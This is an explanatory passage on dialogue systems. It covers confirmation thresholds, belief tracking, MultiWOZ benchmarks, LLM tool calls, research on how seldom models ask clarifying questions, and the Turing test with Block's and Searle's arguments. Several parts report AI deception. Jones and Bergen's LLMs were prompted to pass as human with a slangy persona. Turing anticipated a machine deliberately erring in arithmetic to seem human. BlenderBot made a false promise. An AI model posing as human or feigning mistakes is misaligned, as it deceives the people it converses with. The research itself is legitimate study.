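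Asking does not catch every error, because people sometimes say "yes" without reading. If they missed one error in five, asking would be less useful and the threshold would fall slightly, to about 94%. The calculation also requires confidence scores that match how often the system is right. A system that reports 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time will make four times as many unconfirmed mistakes as its designer expected.

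### Keeping several possible goals in mind

A tracker that stores one value per slot does not record uncertainty. If the recogniser finds two dates plausible, the state contains only the likelier one. Researchers of spoken dialogue developed an alternative in which the system keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every goal the user might have. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reviews this work. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of decisions in which the true situation is hidden. Here the user's goal is hidden, and the system observes only the recogniser's output.

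After each turn the system updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

b′(g′) = k × P(o | g′, a) × Σ_g P(g′ | g, a) × b(g)

In this formula, b(g) is the old probability of goal g, and b′(g′) is the new probability of goal g′. The system's last action is a, and o is what it has just observed. P(o | g′, a) is the chance of observing o after action a if g′ is the user's real goal. The sum allows for the user having changed goals since the last turn. The constant k makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

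Suppose the traveller is on the telephone and the line is bad. The system gives 13 May a probability of 0.8 and 12 May a probability of 0.2. It asks, "On the 13th?", and the recogniser returns "no, the 12th". Say the recogniser would produce this 70% of the time if the traveller wanted the 12th, and 5% of the time, through mishearing, if they wanted the 13th. If the traveller's goal stays the same throughout, the sum reduces to the old probability, and the update is:

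- 12 May: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14
- 13 May: 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04

Dividing each by their total, 0.18, gives 0.78 for 12 May and 0.22 for 13 May. The traveller's answer has moved 12 May ahead of 13 May, but 0.78 is below the threshold of 0.95, so the system should ask again, "The 12th?" Suppose it would hear "yes" 90% of the time from someone who wanted the 12th and 5% of the time from someone who wanted the 13th. If it hears "yes", the probability of 12 May rises to 0.98 and the system can go ahead. A tracker that kept only the top candidate would have stored the 12th straight away without recording how doubtful it was.

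The system can also learn the policy within the same framework. The designer assigns rewards and penalties, much like the 1 and 20 above, and the system learns from many real or simulated conversations which actions bring the highest total reward. According to Young and colleagues, the motives are to make systems robust to speech recognition errors and to avoid the expense of writing complex policies by hand.

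The main difficulty is the number of possible goals. Five slots with ten values each allow 100,000 goals, and the policy must specify an action for every probability distribution over them. Computing an exact solution is infeasible for any realistic system, so researchers use approximations, such as grouping goals together until the conversation gives a reason to separate them.

### Writing the reply

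Once the policy has chosen an action, the system's last step is to put it into words. Commercial systems long relied on templates, which are sentences with gaps for slot values. The template for the confirmation question might be "A seat on [new_date] would cost [price] in total. Shall I change your booking?"

A neural network can also write the sentence. Jurafsky and Martin describe a method in which the training examples contain placeholders instead of names, because no set of examples could include every restaurant. The network produces a sentence such as "[name] has decent service", and a program then inserts the restaurant's name.

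Template replies are often stiff, and a customer who makes three changes will read the same sentence three times. But the price in the reply comes from the database, and the designer can have the system send "Your booking is now for 12 May" only after the booking software confirms the change. BlenderBot had no comparable check when it promised a song by the end of the day.

### Joint goal accuracy and MultiWOZ

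Researchers usually judge a state tracker by its joint goal accuracy, the share of turns in which every slot in the predicted state is correct:

joint goal accuracy = turns with a completely correct state / all turns

One wrong slot makes the whole turn wrong. Because the state carries over between turns, an error in the second turn of a ten-turn conversation can make the remaining turns wrong too.

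The best-known test is MultiWOZ, a collection of more than 10,000 written conversations about hotels, restaurants, trains and other services for visitors to Cambridge. *MultiWOZ 2.2* (2020) recounts that pairs of crowd workers wrote them. One worker played a visitor, following a set of instructions. The other played the system, and after each message filled in the dialogue state, looked at the matching entries in a database and wrote a reply. Researchers call this a Wizard-of-Oz set-up, after the man behind the curtain in the story. It produces natural conversations, but the labels may be less reliable because the workers who entered them also had to keep the conversation going.

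Many of the labels were wrong. Version 2.1 changed 32% of the state labels, across 40% of the turns. Ye and colleagues still found plenty of errors. They spent a month going twice through the 2,000 conversations that researchers use for tuning and testing, and changed labels in 41% of the turns. Some labels were misspelled, such as "Portugese" for a type of restaurant, so a tracker that wrote "Portuguese" was marked wrong on that turn. When a visitor asked for a train after 10:00, the label was 10:15. Another visitor said only that they were planning a trip to Cambridge, but the label recorded that they had no preference about internet access in their hotel.

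Ye and colleagues then tested eight trackers on the old and new labels. The training labels were the same in both cases. Four of the results were:

| Tracker | Joint goal accuracy, version 2.1 | Joint goal accuracy, version 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | 56.4% | 73.6% |
| SOM-DST | 51.2% | 66.8% |
| TripPy | 55.2% | 64.8% |
| TRADE | 45.6% | 55.1% |

STAR gained 17 points when the labels were corrected, so a large part of its apparent errors had been errors in the labels. TripPy scored higher than SOM-DST on the old labels but lower on the new ones, so small differences between systems on the older versions are weak evidence of which is better.

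Accuracy on single slots is much higher. STAR got 97.6% of individual slots right on version 2.1, but most of MultiWOZ's 30 slots are empty at any given moment, and a tracker gets credit for leaving them empty. If errors were independent, 97.6% slot accuracy would give a joint accuracy of about 48%. The actual figure was 56%, because errors tend to occur together in difficult turns. *Beyond More Context* (2025) mainly analyses joint goal accuracy because average slot accuracy is often too close to its maximum to distinguish systems.

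Workers who try to follow the same labelling rules can still interpret a request differently. When a visitor says that "the hotel does not need to have internet though", they may want a hotel without internet or may not care. *MultiWOZ 2.3* (2020) traces inconsistent labels to such differences. To reach perfect joint goal accuracy, a tracker would have to match the labeller's interpretation even when the request is ambiguous.

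Recent scores are still far from 100%. Zhu and colleagues reached 65.2% on MultiWOZ 2.2 by combining specialised models with an LLM. LLMs working alone, from instructions and examples, reached at most 38.4%, but the models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. They also hadn't been trained on MultiWOZ's labelling conventions, which probably explains part of the gap. Speech is harder than text. In *Joint Speech and Text Training for LLM-Based End-to-End Spoken Dialogue State Tracking* (2025), the best result on SpokenWOZ, a similar spoken collection, was 43.0%.

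A system can complete most tasks despite a low joint goal accuracy. Teng and colleagues' system got the complete state right in 58.7% of turns on version 2.1, but gave all the requested information in 87.5% of conversations. A wrong slot may not change which restaurant the database returns, and some of the counted errors were mistakes in the labels. A wrong slot matters more when changing a flight, because a single wrong date is enough to spoil the result.

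### Requests outside the system's scope

An out-of-scope request is one the system was not built to handle. Suppose the airline's system has intents for changing a flight, cancelling it, choosing a seat and checking a departure time. A traveller writes, "Can I give my seat to my sister?" The traveller wants to change the name on the booking, and the system has no intent for that. But the probabilities it assigns to its four intents have to add up to 1, and the word "seat" may lead it to assign most of the probability to choosing a seat. It might then ask whether the traveller would prefer a window or an aisle seat.

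Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal this problem. CLINC150 is a widely used collection of 22,500 requests for 150 intents in ten domains. Teng and colleagues' system chose the right intent for 97.3% of its test requests, all of which belonged to one of the 150 intents. Larson and colleagues, who created CLINC150 in 2019, also collected out-of-scope requests, which belonged to none of them. The classifiers they tested did well on the ordinary requests but did poorly at recognising the out-of-scope ones.

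To handle requests that fit none of the known intents, designers commonly either reject any request whose best intent has a low probability or add an "other" label and train the system on examples of it. A probability cutoff fails when the system gives the wrong intent a high probability, as it may with the request about the sister's seat. The "other" label fails because it has to cover everything else people might say, and no set of examples can represent that.

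Both remedies also reject some valid requests. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are out of scope, and the system catches 40 of them but also rejects 4% of the other 950, which is 38 messages. Nearly half of the 78 "Sorry, I didn't get that" replies would then go to customers whose requests the system could handle. A stricter threshold would catch more out-of-scope messages but also reject more valid ones.

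Rejecting a request is often better than acting on it wrongly, especially if the system explains specifically what went wrong. For example, it might tell a traveller, "I can change dates but not names. Shall I connect you to an agent?" To do this, the system needs to recognise requests for name changes even though it can't carry them out, so designers often add intents for common requests that they expect to turn down.

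### Coverage, cost and rigid conversations

Zhang (2025), in *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality*, identifies two ways systems built from a fixed set of examples fall behind once real customers use them. Customers use wordings and slot values missing from the examples, and the business adds services the examples did not cover. An airline that starts offering carbon offsets needs a new intent, new slots, new policy rules and new replies, as well as new labelled sentences if the NLU is a trained model.

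To measure the effect of new material, Teng and colleagues tested a system on MultiWOZ after training it only on other datasets. They gave it a written description of the slots, their permitted values and the available intents. Its joint goal accuracy was 26.9%, less than half that of the fully trained system, and it gave all the requested information in 63.3% of conversations. A version trained without such descriptions or explicit task instructions scored 3.5% and 9.5% on the same two measures.

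Dialogue systems can now be trained with less labelled data. One system started from Llama 2, an LLM that had already learned English from other text, and needed only 5% of the MultiWOZ training conversations to reach a joint goal accuracy of 50.4% on version 2.0. With all the training data, it reached 55.9%. People who know the business still have to write the frames and the policy, since no collection of conversations contains an airline's rules on refunds.

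The conversations are often rigid. In the strictest design, the system keeps the initiative throughout. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Spoken Language Systems* illustrates this with the prompt "Please say the departure city", which leaves the caller very little freedom. A frame allows more freedom, because a user can fill several slots in one sentence or answer a question the system has not yet asked. But a traveller who is asked for a date may reply "It depends, what would the 12th cost?" This reply gives a condition and a question instead of a value, and the system can handle it only if the designer planned for it.

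Designers have also underestimated how much people want to interrupt. One early spoken system required users to press a key before they could interrupt it. In tests, people talked over it, and the designers had to rebuild it to recognise overlapping speech.

These weaknesses reinforce one another when the system says "Sorry, I didn't get that". The user cannot tell from this message whether the problem was the sound, the wording or the request itself, and so does not know what to change. Most people repeat themselves, and on the telephone they speak more loudly and distinctly, which makes their speech harder to recognise. If the request was out of scope, repeating it cannot help. Transferring the caller after two failures limits the problem if someone is available to take the call.

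## How large language models combined the two designs

An airline can now give the message "Can I go a day earlier, as long as it costs under $50?" to a single LLM, which writes both the reply to the traveller and the commands to the booking software. The same model can chat about what to see in Seattle.

### How one model came to do both jobs

Researchers began merging the parts of task-oriented systems before ChatGPT appeared. Around 2020, several groups trained one language model, such as GPT-2, to write the dialogue state, the next action and the reply one after another as a single piece of text. Teng and colleagues express what such a model learns as a product of probabilities. In simplified form:

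P(state, action, reply) = P(state | conversation) × P(action | conversation, state, database results) × P(reply | conversation, state, database results, action)

The three factors correspond to the tracker, the policy and the reply generator, but one network performed all three functions. It still needed thousands of conversations in which people had labelled the states and actions.

LLMs need far less of this labelling because they learn most of the job from other material. They learn to converse from human text, as BlenderBot did. That training alone doesn't make a model useful to a traveller. On a travel forum, the message after a question may come from someone else with the same problem, so the model may produce a message like that instead of an answer. Instruction tuning uses examples of requests and good answers to make the model likely to answer. Developers usually add preference training,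 in which people or another model compare pairs of answers and the LLM learns to give more answers like the preferred ones.

A model trained this way still can't change a booking. To make this possible, developers describe the available tools to the model and train it to write a tool call when a request needs one. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the conversation for the model to use. In *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?*, Bolshinsky, Kupiec and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone asking about tomorrow's weather in Boston. The model writes a call to a weather function with Boston as the location and tomorrow's date, which they compare to recognising an intent and filling two slots.

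### The flight change as a tool call

A tool's signature consists of its name and the arguments it takes. The airline might describe its booking tool like this:

```
name:         change_flight
description:  Move an existing booking to another date
arguments:
  booking     text, required
  new_date    date, required
  cost_below  amount in dollars, optional
```

A second tool, get_price, takes a booking and a date and returns the total cost of the change. The conversation could then go as follows:

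1. The airline's software gives the model the traveller's message, the two tool descriptions and the record of the booking for 14 May.
2. The model writes `get_price(booking="K7PQ2M", new_date="2026-05-13")`. The software looks up the price and adds the result, $45, to the conversation.
3. The model writes to the traveller, "A seat on 13 May would cost $45 in total. Shall I change your booking?"
4. The traveller agrees, and the model writes `change_flight(booking="K7PQ2M", new_date="2026-05-13", cost_below=50)`.
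5. The booking software makes the change and returns a confirmation, and the model tells the traveller.

Because the price limit is one of the arguments, the booking software can refuse the change if the price has risen to $50 in the meantime. Most of the older parts have a counterpart in this design:

| Task-oriented dialogue system | LLM with tools |
|---|---|
| Intent | The name of the tool |
| Frame | The tool's signature |
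| Slots | The arguments |
| Dialogue state | The text of the conversation so far |
| Dialogue policy | The model's choice between a tool call, a question and an answer |
| Reply generator | The same model |

*Spec-TOD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built directly on this correspondence. Each kind of service, such as hotels, is a function, and its slots are the function's arguments. When a user asks for a "mid-range price hotel on the south side", the model writes a call to the hotel function with the area "south" and the price range "moderate". The function's description lists "expensive", "cheap" and "moderate" as the possible price ranges, so the model must convert "mid-range" into one of them. Older systems used a separate dictionary for this conversion.

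Adding a service requires a new description and the software behind it, but not necessarily new labelled sentences. The conversation text can also hold details that no designer planned for. If the traveller adds "but not if I end up in a middle seat", a frame without a seat slot loses the condition, but an LLM can still take it into account because the words remain in the text it uses to write its next reply.

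### What the system no longer records

The simplest design that combines an LLM with tools keeps no separate record of what the user wants. The first explicit sign of how the model has interpreted a request may be a tool call. When the traveller says "No, the 12th", the old date stays in the text, and Dokme and Heck found that it can continue to influence the model.

There is also no confidence score to trigger a confirmation. An LLM computes a probability for every word it writes, including the "13" in the date, but this is only the probability that the word comes next in the text. It may be high because the model has already written the same date twice, even if that date was wrong. Developers can try to derive a measure of confidence from these probabilities, but the basic design doesn't compare them with a threshold.

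The same message can also lead to different actions. LLMs usually choose each word partly at random, in proportion to its probability. Suppose that after "Can I go a day earlier?" the model asks for confirmation 70% of the time and changes the booking straight away 30% of the time. If ten travellers send the same message in the same situation, the chance that all ten get the same treatment is

0.7¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

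The developer can remove most of this variation by making the model always choose the most probable word. But a slightly different wording, such as "Could I go a day earlier?", may still lead to a different action. A handwritten policy applies the same rule to both messages once NLU has reduced them to the same record.

### Whether explicit structure still helps

Hudeček and Dušek (2023), in *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?*, tested how well LLMs could do the older systems' job without special training. They used five models, including ChatGPT, on MultiWOZ 2.2. At each turn the model identified the kind of service, wrote down the slots that had changed and, after a database query, wrote the reply. In some runs the researchers replaced the model's state with the correct one. ChatGPT did best of the five:

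| | Joint goal accuracy | Success with its own state | Success with the correct state |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, instructions only | 13% | 31% | 47% |
| ChatGPT, with a few examples | 27% | 44% | 68% |
| Best specially trained systems | 60% | 82% | not tested |

Giving ChatGPT the correct state raised its success rate, the share of conversations in which the user reaches the goal, by 16 points without examples and by 24 points with them, so poor tracking accounted for many of its failures. ChatGPT did better with human testers, who could correct its mistakes, than in the automatic test, which allowed no corrections. In 25 conversations with the testers, it completed the whole task 76% of the time, with about one clarification or correction per conversation. All five models are now outdated, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

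The study by Bolshinsky and colleagues asked whether a model writes better customer-service replies if the system first identifies the intent. In the direct version, a model answered the customer's message. In the two-step version, a model first chose an intent, such as account recovery, and the system put that label in front of the message. The researchers used two collections: BiToD, with over 7,000 English and Chinese conversations, and Bitext, with 26,872 synthetic questions and answers covering 27 intents. They compared the replies with reference answers using BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning and has a maximum of 1:

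| Model that writes the reply | Source of the intent | BiToD | Bitext |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o (85% correct) | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | trained classifier (98–99% correct) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | correct label | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| T5, trained on service conversations | none | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| T5, trained on service conversations | trained classifier (98–99% correct) | 0.87 | 0.87 |

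Bolshinsky and colleagues concluded that recognising the intent improves replies, particularly when both models have had special training. But the gain was only 0.01, compared with 0.06 from using the trained T5, a much smaller and older model than GPT-4o, to write the replies. They also planned human ratings but published no figures for them. The test is also a poor measure of actions, because a reply that falsely confirms one can closely resemble the reference answer. GPT-4o is now outdated as well.

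There is better evidence that structure helps small models. Nguyen and colleagues used 10% of the training conversations in MultiWOZ to train Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to write function calls. The model gave users everything they asked for in 75.5% of conversations in version 2.0, compared with 69.8% for a system that used the larger GPT-3.5 with written instructions. But AutoTOD, in which GPT-4 chose its own actions from a description of the available tools, reached 84.4%, close to the 84.9% of the best fully trained system in the comparison. With Llama 2 70B in place of GPT-4, AutoTOD fell to 69.8%. So even in 2024, a strong model could do without much of the older structure that a weaker one needed. All these models are also outdated.

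Newer systems often bring back the state as text. Teng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and three small Qwen2.5 models on 11 collections totaling about 472,000 turns. The models write out the state at each turn, and earlier states, actions and database results stay in the conversation text. The model can then build on an earlier state instead of working everything out again from the user's words. Teng and colleagues found that their training method made the system less likely to pass errors from one step to the next.

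*Collaborative and Proactive Management of Task-Oriented Conversations* (Saedi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose dialogue state holds database-searchable values in slots and any other preferences in a free-text field. The system searches with the slots, then ranks the results by how well they fit the free text. Fixed rules choose the next move, and an LLM handles the language. If nothing in the database matches, the system can suggest a small change to the request. It reached the highest possible scores for finding suitable places and giving the requested information, though only on MultiWOZ conversations about a single kind of service.

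### How seldom LLMs ask

A confirmation rule ensures that a dialogue system asks a question at the right moment. Without one, the system relies on the model to ask, and LLMs have tended to answer instead.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, used 300 conversations between people in emotional support, language teaching and charity fundraising. Before each turn by the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write that turn. They counted three signs of conversational grounding: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". GPT-3.5's turns were on average 77.5% less likely to contain one than the human turns.

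In one lesson, a student describes being the leader of the class, "like the president or mayor". The teacher checks the meaning by asking, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 replies that this is great to hear and that leading a class is a big responsibility. The reply is friendly and fluent, but it doesn't check what the student means or teach the English term.

Preference training seems to be part of the cause. The researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, in stages and tested it along the way. Instruction tuning had no clear effect on how well its grounding matched people's, but the match got worse as preference training continued. In the preference data, 18.4% of the rejected answers contained a question, compared with 13.8% of the preferred ones. This makes sense if raters see one answer at a time, because a question looks like a delay and helps only in the next turn.

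In the emotional support conversations, telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions raised the share of its turns with a follow-up question from 11% to 42%, above the human supporters' 28%. It still often asked questions at different points than the supporters did.

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied real conversations with OpenAI's models from Bing Chat and WildChat, a public collection. Users asked for or offered clarification in 6% of their turns, and the models did so in 2%. Users asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models did. In 45% of their turns, the models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for.

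The threefold difference in clarification is between the models and their users, and human assistants may not clarify more often than the models. In MultiWOZ, where people played the assistant, they clarified in 2% of turns, the same share as the LLMs. Users had to correct a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with the LLMs, but in only 3% with the human assistants. MultiWOZ's users were following written instructions, so their requests were probably clearer to begin with. The gap in follow-up questions is better evidence of a difference between LLMs and human assistants, since users in MultiWOZ asked only 1.7 times as many follow-up questions as the assistants.

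Misunderstandings also tended to follow one another. In WildChat, users reworded or corrected an earlier request in 12% of their opening messages. After such a message, they had a 30% chance of doing so again in the next one.

The researchers then built RIFTS, a test of 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. Some need a clarifying question, some a follow-up question and some neither. Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% expected from guessing. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time otherwise. The researchers deliberately concentrated on messages likely to cause trouble, so these figures don't apply to ordinary use. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, reached 54% when a second model predicted from the opening message whether trouble was likely and, if so, added an instruction to ask a question.

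### Training models to ask

Newer models also tend to answer vague requests without asking for clarification. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) removed information from 250 complete requests to a commercial assistant. For example, a request to summarize an article into five bullet points with a particular focus became "Help me work on this article". GPT-5.4 asked a question about 10.8% of the vaguest requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 3.6%. All three companies have since released newer models.

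Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to ask. They first used another LLM to propose several questions at each point in a conversation and a simulated user to answer them. Each question earned a reward for the missing facts it brought out and for the expected quality of the final answer. The training compares each reward with those of the other questions at the same point:

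advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

training weight = exp(advantage / β)

The constant β controls how strongly the training favours the better questions. Suppose a traveller writes "Help me with my flight" and three possible questions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The best might be "What would you like to change, and to which date?" and the worst "Is there anything else I should know?" The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.24, so the advantages are about 1.2, 0 and −1.2. If β is 1, the best question has nearly 12 times the weight of the worst.

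| Qwen3.5-27B | Asks when the request is very vague | Asks when the request is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With an instruction to ask | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| After training | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The instruction made the model ask questions almost as often when it already had everything it needed as when a fact was missing. GPT-3.5 had similarly asked too many follow-up questions. Training taught the model to tell the two cases apart. But the simulated user always gave the missing fact when asked a suitable question, while real people may be vague again or give up.

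Other researchers reward questions in similar ways. *SpeakRL* (2025) used 25,000 synthetic task dialogues to train a model to ask for missing slots. The training raised the model's success rate by 80% and shortened its dialogues. The trained model's success rate was also about 5% higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.0, which is now outdated. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) scores each question by how well it brings out the missing fact. A fixed copy of a model does the scoring, so the standard stays the same as the trained model changes.

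*Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) found that answering correctly after receiving clarification remained the bottleneck for models. Zhang and colleagues' results on MultiWOZ suggest a similar limit. Training raised Qwen3.5-27B's task success from 11.4% to 24.7%, but GPT-5.4 reached 39.9% without this training. They attribute part of this limit to how well the underlying model carries out the task once it has the information.

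### Assistants that chat and act

By late 2026, ordinary consumers could use LLM assistants that hold a conversation and also act between conversations. OpenAI's are called Dots, and on 2 December the company extended them to ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper subscription. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as a contest with Meta's assistant, Muse. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a television that the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. The assistant checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request "once you approve". Subscribers in the United States approve purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026).

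Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in September. It books, buys and negotiates for its user, and each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, according to Constantin (2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). Muse plans how to fulfil a request and carries out the plan once the user has authorised it. A separate agent, Sentinel, helps prevent it from doing anything online that the user hasn't approved, according to Schenck (2026, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*). Each purchase needs its own approval, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar (2026, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*).

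The approval step serves the same purpose as the handwritten policy's rule that the system must ask the traveller before changing the booking. It applies regardless of how the model interpreted the request or how confident its wording sounds. The user can catch a wrong date only if the approval screen shows the date and they read it. Muse can also call customer service for a user, as ABC News reported in *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). A phone call has no checkout page, so the designers have to decide when during the call the assistant must stop and ask the user.

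## Whether convincing conversation is evidence of understanding

An LLM assistant that answers a request fluently gives the impression that it understood the request. ELIZA could give the same impression by copying the user's words into templates. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since 1950 about how strong this impression is as evidence of understanding.

### Turing's imitation game

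The mathematician Alan Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) he replaced it with a game. A judge types questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the judge, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the judge would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the usual modern version, called the Turing test, the judge converses with a person and a machine and has to pick out the person.

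Turing forecast that in about fifty years a machine would fool an average judge at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning.

Turing argued that we never observe other people's thoughts and instead rely on a "polite convention that everyone thinks", so it would be hard to justify excluding a machine that conversed as well as a person. He did not claim that every thinking machine would pass his test. A machine might fail because it thought very differently from people, much as slow arithmetic would give away a person who pretended to be a machine. He also did not claim to have explained consciousness.

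Turing had demanding conversations in mind. In one, an examiner asks the writer of a sonnet why the poem mentions a summer's day and not a spring day. The writer answers that "spring" wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, and the writer objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing likened this to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". But the imitation game also rewards pretence, and Turing expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic because perfect answers would show that it wasn't human.

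### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner founded the annual contest that Chip Vivant won in 2012. The first contest took place in Boston in November 1991, and the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, one of its referees, described it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). Ten judges talked to six programs and two people for about seven minutes each. The organisers knew that no program could pass an open test, so they limited each conversation to one topic and told judges not to use "trickery or guile".

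Joseph Weintraub's program won, and five of the ten judges took it for a person. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", and it used ELIZA's methods. A reply that made no sense could pass as whimsy, just as PARRY's evasions had passed as paranoia. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, a person who discussed Shakespeare, for a computer. At least one of them thought no human would know so much about the subject.

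Shieber argued that the contest had no clear purpose. Turing had chosen conversation because it allows a judge to raise almost any subject, and the topic limits prevented this. Shieber also thought an annual prize would encourage tricks. He imagined a prize for human-powered flight in 1492, won by someone with springs on their shoes. The next year's competitors would all build bigger springs, because inventing a wing would take far longer than a year.

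*Intelligent Conversational Bot for Massive Online Open Courses (MOOCs)* (2016) reports that Loebner defended the contest as a way to measure the state of the art. The organisers later dropped the topic limits, but programs still had backstories that excused odd replies. *Human-Computer Conversation* recounts that the 1998 winner was presented as a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island.

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

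LLMs made the Turing test much harder for judges. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) describes a public online version in which judges talked to one partner at a time. With its best instructions, GPT-4 was taken for a person in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. ELIZA was taken for a person in 22%, slightly more than GPT-3.5's 20%.

Jones and Bergen then ran the three-party test. They first reported it in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) and added a longer experiment in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. The participants were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They took turns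 as judge and human partner in 1,023 games.

The basic instructions told an LLM that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human. They also included background, such as recent news. The persona version also told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives each program's win rate, the share of games in which the judge chose it over the person. Guessing would produce a rate of 50%.

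| Program | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, basic instructions | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Fifteen-minute conversations gave similar results. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of games and Llama 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. These language models are now outdated, but they were already good enough to pass. GPT-4.5 and Llama passed even without the persona if Turing's 30% forecast is used as the threshold.

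The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. The network, and whatever it understood, was the same in both conditions, so much of the score must depend on conversational style. Jones and Bergen reply that stylistic tricks cannot be the whole explanation, because a program can win only by seeming more human than the real person it is compared with. This is a fair point, though they also note that the human participants might have done better if they too had played a slangy 19-year-old.

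The judges rarely tested for understanding. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried to override the program's instructions, tactics the Loebner rules would probably have forbidden. Some chose ELIZA as the human because they didn't expect an AI to be rude or sarcastic. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how human a program seems rather than directly measuring its intelligence.

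Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that some people infer from such results that LLMs think, some accept that LLMs passed the test but deny that they are intelligent, and others deny that they passed. Three well-known arguments address whether passing would be enough to show intelligence.

### Block's lookup machine

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass the test without any intelligence. His argument, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, runs as follows:

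1. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite.
2. A large team could, in principle, list every conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible.
3. A machine could converse by searching this list. It would find the stored conversations that begin with what the judge has typed, pick one at random and print its next line. After each new message it would search again for conversations that match everything so far.
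4. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every reply.

Block concluded that intelligence depends on how replies are produced as well as on whether they are sensible. He compared the machine to a player who faces two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence that the player is good at chess. Retrieval chatbots similarly reuse replies that people wrote.

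The obvious objection is size. Suppose there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. The number of possible conversations is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and one possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

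This reply works against anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to converse, but it has much less force against treating conversation as evidence of intelligence. No real program can store all those conversations, so one that copes with an hour of unrestricted talk must be using a method that needs less storage, and that method might involve understanding. But Block also pointed out that ordinary people get bored, misread questions and ramble. A program that only has to match them might manage with a modest store of conversations and some of ELIZA's tricks. Weintraub's program suggests this is right for short, restricted conversations.

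### Searle's Chinese Room

In a thought experiment from the same period, Searle (1980), in *The Chinese Room*, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules, in English, for matching one batch to another. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers. The argument has three premises:

1. With good enough rules, the answers would be as convincing as a native speaker's.
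2. The person in the room understands no Chinese and sees only "meaningless squiggles".
3. A computer that runs a program also just follows rules for handling symbols, so it has nothing relevant that the person lacks.

If these are true, running the right program is not enough to understand Chinese. Searle was arguing against "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. He did not object to "weak AI", which uses computers to simulate thought, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains.

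The best reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the person following the rules is only one part of the system. No single brain cell understands Chinese either, and any understanding would belong to the whole system, including the rules and the notes. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, carry them out in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that he is assuming his conclusion, because his ignorance of Chinese shows only that the English speaker carrying out the rules does not understand.

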